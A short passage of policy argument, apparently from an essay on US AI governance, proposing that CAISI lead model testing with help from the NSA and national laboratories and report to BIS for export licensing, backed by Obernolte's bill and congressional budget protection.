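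Dividing the work among agencies looks better than moving it all to one. CAISI could lead the testing, call on the NSA for cyber and the laboratories for weapons, and send its findings to BIS, which would decide on licences. This would use existing expertise and keep the people who measure a model separate from those who rule on its export. Obernolte's bill would help by giving the centre a basis in law. A legal basis was not enough to protect the Pentagon's testing office, so Congress would also have to safeguard the centre's budget and insist on receiving its reports.
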